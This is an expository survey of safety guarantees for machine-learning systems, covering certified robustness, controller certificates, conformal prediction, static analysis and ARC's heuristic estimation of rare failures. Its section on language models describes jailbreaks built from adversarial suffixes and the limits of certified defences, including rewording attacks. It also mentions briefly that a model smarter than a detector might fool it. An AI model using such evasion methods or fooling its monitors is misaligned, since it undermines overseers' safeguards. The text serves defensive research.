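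For example, a network trained on 60,000 images might have a divergence of 5,000 nats. In the square-root formula, another 1,000 nats raises the penalty from 20.4% to 22.4%, so the change improves the bound only if it cuts the training error by more than two percentage points. Ordinary training would make the change for any cut in training error, which is one reason its bounds are so often vacuous.

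The MNIST bound of about 2.3% mentioned earlier came from this approach. The network's test error is less than one percentage point above that of ordinary convolutional networks, and even this small loss of accuracy may be avoidable. Göring and colleagues obtained a bound of 2.6% for a ResNet-18 trained in the usual way, and their bound covers the fixed network instead of a randomized one.

### Controllers that come with a certificate

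Controller designers can avoid the step-by-step growth of reachable sets by finding a function that proves safety for all future steps at once. A *Lyapunov function* V assigns each state a number that is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere. This number falls at every step, much as a ball loses energy while it settles at the bottom of a bowl. Under suitable conditions, this proves that the system approaches its goal.

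In the reachability example, the cart's distance from 0 halves at each step. With V = x², each step therefore cuts V to a quarter of its value. The advantage is that one line of algebra proves this for every future step.

A *barrier function* proves the weaker claim that the system never enters an unsafe region. The function is at most zero at every starting state, positive at every unsafe state, and never rises above zero while the controller runs. Suppose the cart starts within 1 metre of the goal and the edge of a platform is 2 metres from the goal. The function |x| − 1 works even if the controller's movement is off by up to 0.05 metres, because from any position within 1 metre of the goal, the cart's next position is within 0.55 metres of it.

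For a neural controller, designers can train a second network to serve as V, as Chang, Roohi and Gao described in 2019. The training loss penalizes sampled states where V fails to fall. A verifier then searches the whole region for states that break the rule, and any counterexample it finds is added to the training data. These steps repeat until the verifier proves that no counterexample remains. Because both networks can change, the controller can learn behaviour that is easier to certify.

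The loop may never end, because a suitable V might not exist or the verifier might run out of time. Designers can make the proof easier by shrinking the region, but a certificate that covers only a cart already at its goal is useless. As with reachable sets, the proof depends on the equations of motion.

### Leaving the complex controller unproved

The *simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, provides a safety guarantee without any proof about the complex controller that normally runs the system. It adds a simple backup controller that engineers can verify and a switch between the two. Engineers first prove that the backup can always keep the system safe from any state in a certain set, called the *recoverable set*. Before each step, the switch checks that the system will stay safe during the step and end it inside the recoverable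 set, whatever the complex controller does. If the check fails, the backup takes over.

For example, a warehouse robot might have a top speed of 2 metres per second and brake at 2 metres per second squared. If the switch checks every half second, the robot can travel 1 metre between checks and then needs another metre to stop. The switch can leave the complex controller running as long as the nearest fixed obstacle is more than 2 metres ahead. The proof doesn't depend on how that controller works, so it holds even if the controller is a neural network with billions of parameters or has a serious bug.

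Sha (2001) gives the Boeing 777 as an example of the idea. The plane's main flight controller was new and sophisticated, and a secondary controller used control laws from the older 747.

A looser proof makes the system perform worse. If the engineers could prove only that the robot stops within 3 metres instead of 1, the switch would act at 4 metres. In a crowded warehouse, something is nearly always that close, so the backup would drive almost all the time. The system would be safe, but the company would get little benefit from the complex controller. A tighter analysis of the backup would reduce this loss, and it is much easier than analysing the neural network because the backup is simple.

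The architecture needs a reliable measurement of the system's state, a definition of danger and a backup that works. For a warehouse robot, braking is a backup that works. A chatbot can refuse to answer, but refusing may harm someone who urgently needs medical advice. Also, no equation gives the last moment when a conversation is still recoverable.

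## Replacing certainty with a high-probability guarantee

When a guarantee that holds with certainty is too loose to use, developers can settle for a tighter one that holds with high probability. Suppose one analysis proves that a drone will always stay within 500 kilometres of its launch site, and another shows that it will stay within 50 metres on all but one flight in a million. The 50-metre claim is far more useful to a regulator deciding whether the drone may fly near a school. It is also sound if the error rate is correct, because it allows for the one bad flight.

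The value of a high-probability guarantee depends on where the randomness comes from. In some methods, the defender generates random numbers that an attacker can't control. In others, the probability rests on an assumption about which situations will arise, which an attacker can violate.

### Randomized smoothing

*Randomized smoothing* builds a new classifier out of an existing one. To classify a photograph, the smoothed classifier adds random noise to every pixel value, runs the original network, repeats this many times and returns the most frequent answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker can move the photograph without changing that answer. If the most frequent class has probability at least p under the noise, and p is more than one half,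 the answer stays the same for every change smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹(p) is how many standard deviations above the mean a point must be for a fraction p of a bell curve's area to lie to its left. It is 0 for p = 0.5 and about 1 for p = 0.84.

The proof covers the worst network consistent with p. Moving the photograph a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. This helps an attacker most when the network's decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to the move, with a share p of the cloud on the correct side. After the move, the share still on the correct side is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is less than R. The argument does not depend on the network's size or design. The result is also tight, meaning that no larger radius can be certified if p is all that anyone knows about the network.

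Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the certifier estimates it from samples. If all n noisy copies get the same answer, p is at least α^(1/n), except with probability α. This is the held-out bound applied to noisy copies of one image instead of test cases. If all 100,000 copies get the same answer and α = 0.001, the lower limit on p is about 0.99993, so R is about 3.8σ, or 0.95 when σ is 0.25.

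| Unanimous copies | Lower limit on p | Radius | Radius at σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ | 1.09 |

These are the best possible results, even for a network that gives every image the same answer and so has an infinite true radius. Using ten times as many copies cuts the unexplained share, 1 − p, to a tenth, but adds little to the radius because the tails of a bell curve are so thin. Certifying 4σ takes about 218,000 unanimous copies, and 5σ takes about 24 million. Adding more noise increases the radius faster, but it also makes the image harder for the network to recognize.

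On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of a sample of 500 photographs at a distance of 0.5 and 37% at a distance of 1. The smoothed classifier for distance 1 had a standard accuracy of 57%. LipNeXt's certified accuracy at that distance was only 22.4% in 2026, so accepting a 0.1% chance of error per certificate gave a much stronger result seven years earlier, with an ordinary ResNet-50. The main drawback was computation, which took 110 seconds per photograph. As with LipNeXt, the radius limits total distance, and a distance of 0.95 spread evenly over a photograph changes each value by only about 0.6 brightness steps.

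The certified radius applies to an ideal classifier that averages over all possible noise. The classifier used in practice takes a vote over a limited number of noisy copies of the input and abstains when the vote is too close. It abstained on 12% of ImageNet photographs with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker who stays inside the certified radius may still be able to make the vote close enough to force an abstention.

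### Guarantees against random noise

*PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) instead treats the change to the input as random. It starts from the linear bounds that CROWN and similar verifiers compute. In the worst case, every pixel changes in the direction that hurts the network most, but if the pixels change independently and at random, most of the changes cancel.

Suppose all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit have equal influence on the margin and each can change by up to 1 unit. In the worst case, the changes add up to 784 units. If they are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, their sum stays below about 120 units with 99.99% probability.

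The gain in certified pixel change is smaller than this example suggests, partly because the linear bounds become looser as the allowed range grows. By accepting a 0.01% failure probability, Weng and colleagues increased the certifiable change on ReLU networks by 1.6% to 78.9%. The largest gain was on a tiny MNIST network, from 0.027 to 0.049. For a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, the gain was 1.6% with one linear bound and 10.6% with a tighter one. Lowering the confidence further made little difference on an MNIST network with 1,024 neurons per layer, where the certifiable change was 0.0556 at 99.99% confidence and 0.0582 at 5%.

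The paper's abstract describes a guarantee against "any" perturbation of limited size, but the theorem covers only random ones. That guarantee suits sensor noise or rounding errors. An attacker would line up all the pixel changes in the harmful direction, and the method improves on a worst-case guarantee by treating that alignment as improbable.

### Reachable sets from simulation

Engineers can also estimate a reachable set by simulation. Suppose they want a tube that will contain a quadrotor's flights. They fix the tube's centre line and shape, run 3,000 simulated flights from random starting states, and widen the tube until it holds all of them. They can then use the held-out bound to state with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of flights will leave the tube.

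Fitting the set more closely to the data takes more flights. If the engineers fit an upper and a lower limit to each of the quadrotor's 12 states, they choose 24 numbers instead of one. The *scenario approach*, a theory from control engineering, then requires about 33,000 flights for the same claim. This is still far fewer than the 16.8 million cells that two rounds of partitioning would create, and the controller can be any size because the method only needs to run it. *Conformal* versions let a chosen share of the simulated flights fall outside the tube, so a few extreme flights do not make it too wide to be useful.

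The probability in these claims is over the starting states and disturbances that the simulator draws. In the docking problem from the reachability competition, the spacecraft has the least room for error at one corner of its starting region. Suppose it fails only when all four starting values are in the tenth of their ranges nearest that corner. If the simulator draws starting states uniformly, one start in 10,000 is in that corner, and 3,000 simulations have a 74% chance of missing it. The claim that at most 0.1% of flights fail would still be true, but the spacecraft would fail regularly if a faulty thruster kept putting it in that corner.

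### Prediction sets that contain every answer

*Conformal prediction* makes a classifier return a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. It needs *calibration* examples, which are labelled examples not used in training. Each gets a score for how badly the classifier did on it, for instance 1 minus the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. With 999 calibration examples and a target of 95%, the threshold is the 950th smallest score. For a new input, the set contains every label whose score is no higher than the threshold. If new inputs come from the same source as the calibration examples, the set contains the right label at least 95% of the time, however bad the classifier is.

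A bad classifier can still have a valid guarantee if it returns large sets. One that had learned nothing about digits would need to include about nine of the ten digits in each set to capture the correct digit 90% of the time. A set of all ten always contains the correct digit, but it is vacuous because it rules nothing out. Even an excellent classifier can return such sets if it has too little calibration data. With a 99.9% target and 500 calibration examples, the formula requires the 501st smallest score, which does not exist, so every set must contain every label. At least 999 examples are needed to avoid this.

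Coverage alone therefore doesn't show whether the sets are useful. A program could reach 95% without looking at the images, by returning all the labels 95% of the time and an empty set otherwise. Anyone reporting coverage should also report the size of the sets. The 95% is also an average, so a method can reach it by covering all of the common cases that make up 90% of the data and only half of the rarer cases that make up the other 10%.

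### When an attacker chooses the input

The objection that attackers do not choose at random completely defeats some of these guarantees but does not affect others.

| Method | What is random | Guarantee if an attacker chooses the input |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | Noise that the defender adds | The radius still holds |
| PROVEN | Changes to the pixels | None |
| Reachable sets from simulation | Starting states and disturbances | None |
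| Conformal prediction | Which examples arrive | None |

A smoothing certificate covers every change within its radius, including the worst one. The 0.1% is the chance that the defender drew unlucky noise while estimating p, and an attacker cannot raise it without predicting that noise. An attacker who submits a million images might still get up to 1,000 false certificates at α = 0.001. The defender can reduce α to one in a million with the same 100,000 copies, and the largest radius it can certify falls only from 0.95 to 0.91.

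The other three guarantees are useful when nothing is searching for failures, as when the only disturbance to a drone is ordinary weather. They are less useful when a route planner searches thousands of routes for the fastest one, because it might choose a manoeuvre that the random simulations hardly ever tried and so expose a weak point in the drone.

### Certificates for language models

Attackers search for the weak points of language models. In a *jailbreak*, a user words a request so that the model answers something it would normally refuse. Some programs automate this by adding a string of nonsense, typically 20 tokens long, to the end of a harmful request.

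*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) certifies a filter that screens requests before they reach the model. Its method, *erase-and-check*, deletes tokens from the end of the prompt one at a time, runs the filter on each shortened version, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker has added up to 20 tokens to the end, one of the first 20 shortened versions is the original request. The attack therefore fails whenever the filter flags the original request, and a filter based on Llama 2 flagged 92% of harmful prompts. The guarantee holds however the attacker found the extra tokens.

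The Llama 2 filter accepted 97% of harmless prompts, so it did not pass this test simply by flagging everything. The main limit is computation. Guarding against up to 20 tokens added at the end of a prompt takes 20 extra checks, but if those tokens could be anywhere in a 40-token prompt, the filter would have to check about 600 billion versions. Kumar and colleagues stopped at three scattered tokens with Llama 2 and at six with a smaller, faster filter, which took 28 seconds per prompt at six. The certificate covers only added tokens, so an attacker can avoid it by rewording the request.

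SmoothLLM (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) applies smoothing to the model itself. It makes several copies of the prompt, changes random characters in each, and follows the majority of the responses. The certificate assumes that an attack is *k-unstable*, meaning that it fails whenever at least k characters change in the string the attacker adds to the prompt. In the attacks on Llama 2, prompts averaged 168 characters, 95 of them in the added string. If SmoothLLM changes 16 characters in each copy and k is 8, a single copy defeats the attack about 78% of the time, and a vote among ten copies defeats it about 99% of the time.

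These figures depend on the attack being as fragile as the assumption requires. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this and found that success rates decline gradually as more characters are changed. One of their fitted curves for Llama 2 gives a success rate of about 10% after ten changed characters and levels off at about 4%. They revised the certificate to allow a small share of altered copies to succeed, and they estimate that share from known attacks. This is more realistic, but it still assumes that the attacker does not adapt. Robey and colleagues did try an adaptive attack, and it worked no better than the ordinary one. That result is encouraging, but it does not guarantee that other adaptive attacks would fail.

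Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, add a step that repairs each damaged copy, for example by paraphrasing it. Their theorem guarantees that the defence succeeds 95% of the time with ten copies if each copy alone leads to a refusal at least 89% of the time. With 100 copies, the required refusal rate falls to 62%. Voting strengthens a defence that usually works, but nobody can know the single-copy refusal rate for an attack that does not exist yet.

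Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, avoid assumptions of this kind. They certify a detector of harmful prompts that sees copies with some tokens randomly masked or replaced. Suppose each token is masked with probability β and the attacker substitutes d tokens. With probability β^d, the mask hides all the substitutions, and the detector sees what it would have seen without an attack. So

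detection rate under attack ≥ detection rate without attack − (1 − β^d).

With β = 0.1 and two substitutions, β^d is 0.01, so the bound is vacuous unless the detector flags more than 99% of masked copies of the original prompt.

The next table compares certified sizes with real attacks. For erase-and-check, it gives the largest sizes tested. For smoothing, it gives averages.

| Certificate | What the attacker may do | Certified size | Size of typical attacks |
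|---|---|---|---|
| Erase-and-check, Llama 2 | Add tokens at the end | 30 tokens | 20 tokens |
| Erase-and-check | Insert scattered tokens | 3 to 6 tokens | No known attack in 2023 |
| Token smoothing, GPT-4o | Substitute tokens anywhere | 2.02 tokens | 20 tokens |
| Token smoothing, Llama-3-8B | Substitute tokens after the first ten | 6.41 tokens | 20 tokens |
| Character smoothing, Llama-3-8B | Substitute characters after the first ten tokens | 5.26 characters | 95 characters |

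Even the smoothing figures depend on a very sensitive detector, one that rejects a prompt if it flags about one noisy copy in 22,000. When Chen and colleagues raised that threshold to one in ten, the average radius in a set of whole-prompt tests fell to zero. Masking every token after the first ten gives an infinite radius, because nothing the user writes there can affect the detector, but the detector would then also miss a harmful request that began at the eleventh token.

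Attacks of 20 tokens did much less damage than the certificates allow. Against the strongest attack, Llama-3-8B with random token replacement still refused 82% of harmful requests. Chen and colleagues suspect that the noise mainly makes successful attacks hard to find, so the true robustness may be much lower.

For short prompts, better mathematics could not raise the certified size much, because GPT-4o's certificate already covers 2.02 token substitutions on average. Chen and colleagues estimated that an attacker could make only 2.12 on average before the request might stop being harmful. The gap is wider for long prompts. When they repeated each request five times, their estimate rose to 14.6 tokens, but the certificates covered fewer than seven.

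Not every published certificate is sound. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, also hide random tokens and take a majority vote. They call the result "deterministic", although it relies on random samples, and their printed condition for certification is too weak. Suppose each copy shows five of a prompt's ten tokens, and 60% of copies lead to a refusal. The condition certifies the refusal against any change to one token. But half of the copies show that token, and if all of them switch from refusal to compliance, refusals fall to 10%.

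A company may also settle for a guarantee about attacks like those it has already seen. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) describes a search for instructions that make a language model a good filter. The user limits the share of attacks that the filter may miss, and the search selects instructions that let through as many harmless prompts as possible within that limit. On four datasets, the resulting filters stayed within the limit on held-out attacks. The guarantee does not extend to new kinds of attack, and the paper recommends the method as one layer of defence, alongside monitoring.

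## Giving up soundness in the open

Suppose a programmer has time to investigate 100 warnings about a large program and can choose between two analysers. The sound one reports all 50 of the program's real faults, but they are scattered among 5,000 warnings. The other misses ten faults and reports the other 40 in a list of 50 warnings. The programmer would repair about one fault with the sound tool and 40 with the other. The sound tool does better only if somebody works through more than about 4,000 of its warnings.

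The second tool improves safety more in that week, provided its makers disclose that it misses faults. A user who mistakes it for a sound analyser will think the program has no faults left after 40 repairs.

### Coverity and the cost of false alarms

Researchers who analyse ordinary software argued about this trade long before anyone tried to verify large neural networks. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey et al., 2010) describes the experience of Coverity, a company that began selling a bug-finding tool in 2002. The tool looks for errors such as memory corruption in source code without running it. It is unsound by design and can skip code that causes many false alarms or is too hard to analyse, sometimes whole files. By the end of 2009, about 700 customers had licensed it for more than a billion lines of code.

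Coverity found that users started to ignore its tool when more than about 30% of the reports were false. They then dismissed complicated real bugs as false alarms, which lowered their trust further. The company aimed to keep the false alarm rate below 20% for its established checks, and when it had to choose, it usually preferred raising fewer false alarms to finding more bugs. For years it also left out checks for concurrency errors, which arise when parts of a program run at the same time. The tool could find these errors, but many users couldn't follow the explanations.

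Even simple checks found serious faults. One that a Coverity developer wrote as a quick exercise exposed an error in the X Window System, the software behind many Unix desktops. A programmer had left out a pair of brackets, so a test of the user's privileges compared the wrong value with zero, and any local user could take full control of the machine.

The drawback is that missed errors are hard to notice. For more than nine months, a bug made an early research version of the tool ignore most uses of arrays. Users may complain about a false alarm, but when the tool misses an error, its output is the same as for clean code. Users who are told only that a tool is unsound still don't know how much it misses.

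### Saying what the analysis leaves out

Livshits and colleagues wrote in 2015 that they knew of no realistic tool for analysing whole programs that avoided deliberate unsoundness (*In Defense of Soundiness*). They blamed a few awkward language features. In JavaScript, for example, *eval* runs text as program code, and the text may not exist until the program is running. A sound analyser has to assume that the text could do almost anything, so a single *eval* can make its results useless. Practical analysers often assume that *eval* does nothing, unless they can work out the text in advance.

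Livshits and colleagues call an analysis *soundy* if it covers most of a language soundly but leaves out specific features that experts know are difficult to analyse. They ask researchers to name those features and measure how much the omissions matter. A claim to be "sound except for *eval*" means little when nearly all large JavaScript programs use *eval*. One way to test the effect of an omission is to run the program and look for behaviour that the analysis ruled out.

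The necessary data was often missing. Livshits and colleagues asked experts for a reliable survey of how often C and C++ programs use dangerous features, and nobody could name one.

### Astrée, a sound analyser for one family of programs

Researchers at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris took the opposite approach with Astrée, a sound analyser they began developing in 2001. It looks for run-time errors, such as division by zero or a number too large for its storage. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, 2003) explains how they made it precise enough for one family of control programs.

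They started with a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could assume its alarms were false. They traced sample alarms back to the imprecise step in the analysis, improved that step and ran the tool again. Each improvement typically removed dozens of alarms, and sometimes hundreds. On their main program, which had 132,000 lines, false alarms fell from 1,200 to 11, and to three on some versions.

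Some improvements came from knowledge of control engineering. École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* gives the example of a signal filter whose output is 1.5 times the previous output, minus 0.7 times the one before, plus a contribution from the input. An analysis that tracks only ranges would compute a range that grows almost 1.9-fold per step, as with the filter in the section on reachability. Astrée can use ellipses, which suit this kind of motion much better, and proves that the output always stays between −1,327.05 and 1,327.05.

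In November 2003, Astrée proved that the main flight-control software of the Airbus A340 had no run-time errors. The analysis took 80 minutes on a PC and produced no false alarms. *AstréeA*, a paper on a related analyser, argues that this result disproved the belief that sound analysers for large programs are too imprecise to use.

Verification requires far fewer false alarms than bug-finding does. Coverity's 20% target is a share of the tool's reports, while Astrée's developers count false alarms as a share of the operations in the program. If 1% of 100,000 operations cause false alarms and the program has ten real faults, engineers have 1,010 reports to investigate, 99% of them false. Blanchet and colleagues estimate that, at a 5% rate, clearing the false alarms by hand in a program of a few hundred thousand lines would take several person-years. Souyris and Delmas of Airbus write in *Experimental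 Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* that even the few false alarms left by the specialised tool must be reduced to zero.

| | Coverity | Astrée |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | Almost any that customers bring | C without recursion or dynamic memory allocation |
| Code it can't handle | Skips it | Rejects it with an error message |
| Real errors of the kinds it checks | Misses some | Reports all |
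| False alarms | Target of under 20% of reports | None on the A340 software |

Astrée's success doesn't contradict Livshits and colleagues, who were writing about entire mainstream languages. Astrée could be both sound and precise because the aircraft programs it analyzed already used only a small part of C. A web browser constantly allocates memory as it runs, so its developers could not use the same method without rewriting it. The case for an unsound tool is therefore much stronger for browsers than for flight control. Even for flight control, Astrée proves only the absence of run-time errors, so a program that passes can still steer an aircraft the wrong way.

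### Presuming independence

As with the browser, nobody has found a restricted design for large language models that is both easy to verify and as capable. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems from acting against human intentions, hopes to estimate these models' behaviour without proving limits on it. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) set out the idea in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. If two events have no known connection, the estimated chance that both happen is the product of their separate chances. Anyone who notices a connection can then argue for changing the estimate.

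The first toy network in the section on certified robustness had two neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). Suppose x is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. Each neuron's output exceeds 0.5 a quarter of the time, so the first estimate of the chance that both do is

1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, or about 6%.

Somebody then points out that both neurons depend on the same x, which cannot be above 0.5 and below −0.5 at once. The estimate falls to zero, which is correct. Interval propagation overlooked the same connection, but its upper limit of 2 on the sum of the outputs was still true, whereas the estimate of 1/16 was wrong.

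Christiano and colleagues want a *heuristic estimator*, a program that returns a best guess for a quantity, given a set of arguments about it. A verifier that finds no proof returns "unknown", while a heuristic estimator always returns a number. That number doesn't account for the risk that the arguments miss a connection. For example, a number x near 10,000 has roughly a one in ten chance of being prime, so if the chances for x and x + 1 were independent, both would be prime about one time in a hundred. The same reasoning implies, with probability 1, that there are infinitely many such pairs. There is only one, 2 and 3, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even and 2 is the only even prime.

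An estimator can reduce such mistakes by tracking *covariances*, which measure how pairs of quantities vary together, and *cumulants*, which extend the idea to larger groups. *Cumulant propagation* does this step by step through a calculation and treats any cumulant it isn't tracking as zero.

That default can produce impossible answers. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and Y has a covariance of 0.9 with both X and Z. If the estimator sets the covariance of X and Z to 0, its estimate for the mean of (X − 2Y + Z)² is −1.2, although a square can't be negative. A better guess for the missing covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which gives an estimate of 0.42. Christiano and colleagues did not know how to extend this fix efficiently to larger groups, and no estimator they knew of had all the properties they wanted.

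### Estimating rare failures

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is especially interested in failures too rare to appear in tests. Its *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. The chance of all three is 10^-18, so testers would need about 10^18 random trials to see one catastrophe. Someone who knew the structure could estimate each condition's probability separately and multiply the results, using a total of about 3 million trials. That figure is optimistic, since a million trials have a 37% chance of missing a one-in-a-million event, but even 100 times as many trials would be a tiny fraction of 10^18.

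ARC researchers have tested two ways of estimating the probability of rare outputs from small language models. *Activation extrapolation* fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and uses it to estimate how often extreme values occur. *Importance sampling* tries inputs that are more likely to cause the rare output, then corrects for having favoured them. In his talk *Low probability estimation*, ARC's Jacob Hilton reports that methods using a model's internals beat plain random sampling. Importance sampling did best, so the experiments are better evidence for a directed search than for heuristic arguments.

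In 2025, ARC made beating random sampling its main goal. Its researchers believe that every network has a fairly short explanation of its structure that would let an estimator do at least as well as sampling in the same time. They call this conjecture the *matching sampling principle*. The estimator must compute its answer from the network's structure, without generalising from a sample of outputs.

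*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) proves a result of this kind for simple networks with random weights. It considers estimating a network's average output when the inputs follow a normal distribution. Sampling to within an error of ε takes time proportional to n²/ε², where n is the number of neurons per layer. A refined version of cumulant propagation takes time proportional to n/ε² when ε is suitably small, so it is faster than sampling if the layers are wide enough.

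In practice, the method also needed fewer arithmetic operations than sampling to reach the same accuracy on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, sometimes less than a hundredth as many, according to Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*. With as many operations as a million samples require, it could sometimes estimate a probability of one in 100 million to within 30%. A million random samples would miss an event that rare 99% of the time.

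| Problem | ARC's result against plain sampling |
|---|---|
| Rare outputs of small language models | Better, with importance sampling the best method |
| Share of space that satisfies many random linear conditions (2025) | Competitive in theory and in practice |
| Two-layer networks with a trained second layer (2025) | Partial progress |
| Wide networks with random weights (2026) | Better per operation, but often slower in running time |
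| A 432-parameter network from ARC's AlgZoo collection | A match would be a major breakthrough |

The last row shows how far the method is from practical use. Training can create complicated connections between neurons that random weights almost never produce, and the estimator ignores most of them. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* still describes random sampling as "a challenging baseline" for networks with hundreds of parameters, while GPT-3 has 175 billion.

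### Errors that overlap and arguments chosen to mislead

Heuristic estimates can be badly wrong when failures occur together. Suppose a company screens harmful requests with a filter and a separate monitor, and each misses one in 1,000. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same request about one time in a million. But if half of each system's misses are requests in a language that neither handles, both miss at least one request in 2,000, which is at least 500 times the estimate.

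Testing can catch a mistake of this size. In a test of 10,000 harmful requests, the company would expect about five joint misses, while the estimate predicts only one joint miss per hundred such tests. But if each system missed only one request in a billion, no affordable test would reveal the overlap, so the estimate is hardest to check for very rare failures, which are the main reason for wanting it.

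ARC replies that if a network's real average differs from the estimate by more than chance could explain, some structure must be responsible, and a good explanation should include it. To find such explanations, ARC hopes to record the structure as it forms by running a second algorithm alongside training, and would accept doubling the compute used for training. If this worked, it would answer the objection, but ARC has not yet shown that it works for any fully trained network.

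An adversary can also mislead an estimator with true arguments. Suppose a list contains 300 hidden numbers, of which 100 are 2 and 200 are −1, so the total is 0. The estimator assumes each number it hasn't seen is 0 on average. An adversary who reveals only the 2s can raise the estimated total to 200. Debate doesn't solve the problem, because if an opponent answers each 2 by revealing a −1, the estimate is still 100 after 100 rounds. The conclusion of a valid proof, by contrast, holds no matter who supplies the proof or what they leave out.

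Christiano and colleagues accept this objection and give similar examples. They reply that the estimates are still reasonable when nobody has selected the arguments to mislead, and that the problem seems to affect only badly behaved quantities. Having a fixed algorithm write the explanation during training would also leave less room for cherry-picking.

Neither reply protects against an attacker who chooses the model's inputs, because the estimate is an average over a stated range of inputs. ARC proposes to search for the inputs that make the estimated chance of catastrophe highest, then train the model to behave safely on them. This requires a reliable detector of catastrophic outputs, and ARC acknowledges that a model smarter than the detector might fool it.

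### Testing and model evaluations

Ordinary testing is the most common way of giving up soundness. The held-out bound is sound for new cases like those in the test, but developers usually want to know how a model will behave in kinds of situations they did not test. When they treat good test results as evidence about those situations, they are making an estimate without a guarantee.

This is often a sensible choice. Testers can evaluate a model of any size, and every harmful answer they confirm is a real fault that developers can try to fix. As with Coverity, finding nothing may only mean that testers looked in the wrong places. Christiano and colleagues add that it is hard to detect by testing when a model gives the right answer for an unexpected reason, which might not hold elsewhere.

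Evaluation reports can also follow the advice from Livshits and colleagues by listing the languages, tools and kinds of attack that the testers left out, and estimating how often each will come up in use. If the testers tried only English prompts and a third of users write in other languages, readers can then see that the results do not cover those users.

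## Guarantees about a model of the world, and the dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Testing covers only the situations testers try. To cover the rest, engineers can describe mathematically how the world behaves and prove that a system stays safe in every case the description allows. Dalrymple and colleagues propose this for powerful AI systems and compare current testing with early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and collapses became rare only after engineers understood structures better.

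A proof about an image classifier relates inputs to outputs, but a proof that a robot never injures anyone must also relate outputs to their consequences, so it requires a description of the robot's surroundings.

### World model, specification and verifier

Suppose an AI system operates the gates of a dam. The world model describes how the water level responds to the gates and the weather. The specification might require the yearly chance of water flowing over the top to stay below one in a million. The system may move the gates only in ways the verifier has approved.

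Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table gives three levels from each scale.

| Component | Scale | Low level | Middle level | Top level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0–5 | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
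| Specification | 0–7 | 1: human judges use their intuition | 4: logical rules in which neural networks define some concepts | 7: a complete account of everything people might want |
| Verifier | 0–10 | 1: improvised tests | 6: an estimate that would become exact if it ran for ever | 10: a sound bound with a proof that people can read and check |

The scale for verifiers measures soundness but not tightness. Level 9 requires a sound bound on the probability of failure, and a bound of 100% is always sound. The formal definition excludes vacuous guarantees by requiring the verifier's result to lie in a "permissible set", but somebody still has to choose that set.

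The definition of "guaranteed safe" is broader than it sounds, because it includes "asymptotic guarantees" as well as proofs and bounds on the probability of harm. An asymptotic guarantee can be an estimate that approaches the right answer as the computer keeps running. At any given moment that estimate could be too low, so it is not a sound bound. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves say that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above.

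The definition also requires the world model to include every future effect that matters to the specification. The model should overapproximate these effects, but only "if feasible". Without an overapproximation, something the model rules out may still happen in the real world, and the proof would not cover it. Most of the dispute over guaranteed safe AI is about whether such a model is feasible.

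### How errors in the model add up

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a world model may be wrong, and they give a formula for the consequences. Suppose a verifier has proved that a system meets its specification in the model for n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The real system should then meet the specification with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n.

| Steps | Guarantee if ε = 0.1% | Guarantee if ε = 0.001% |
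|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | 99.99% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 99.0% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 95.1% |

A controller that acts once a second takes 5,000 steps in less than an hour and a half. A guarantee of 0.7% isn't vacuous, because it is slightly better than the trivial value of 0%, but it is useless for any practical decision. The real system may be much safer, because many errors in a model do no harm.

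The formula works only if ε limits the chance of an error at each step given that none has happened yet. Suppose a model makes exactly one error in every 1,000 steps, at a random step. The probability of an error at each step is 0.1%, but the probability of completing all 1,000 steps without an error is 0%, while the formula gives 36.8%.

As one remedy, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest verifying the system for a short period at a time, after which the operators must verify it again or move it to a safe mode. With ε at 0.1%, a ten-step period has a guarantee of 99%. But over a hundred such periods, or 1,000 steps, the guarantee is still 36.8%. Verifying again helps only if the operators have learned something in the meantime.

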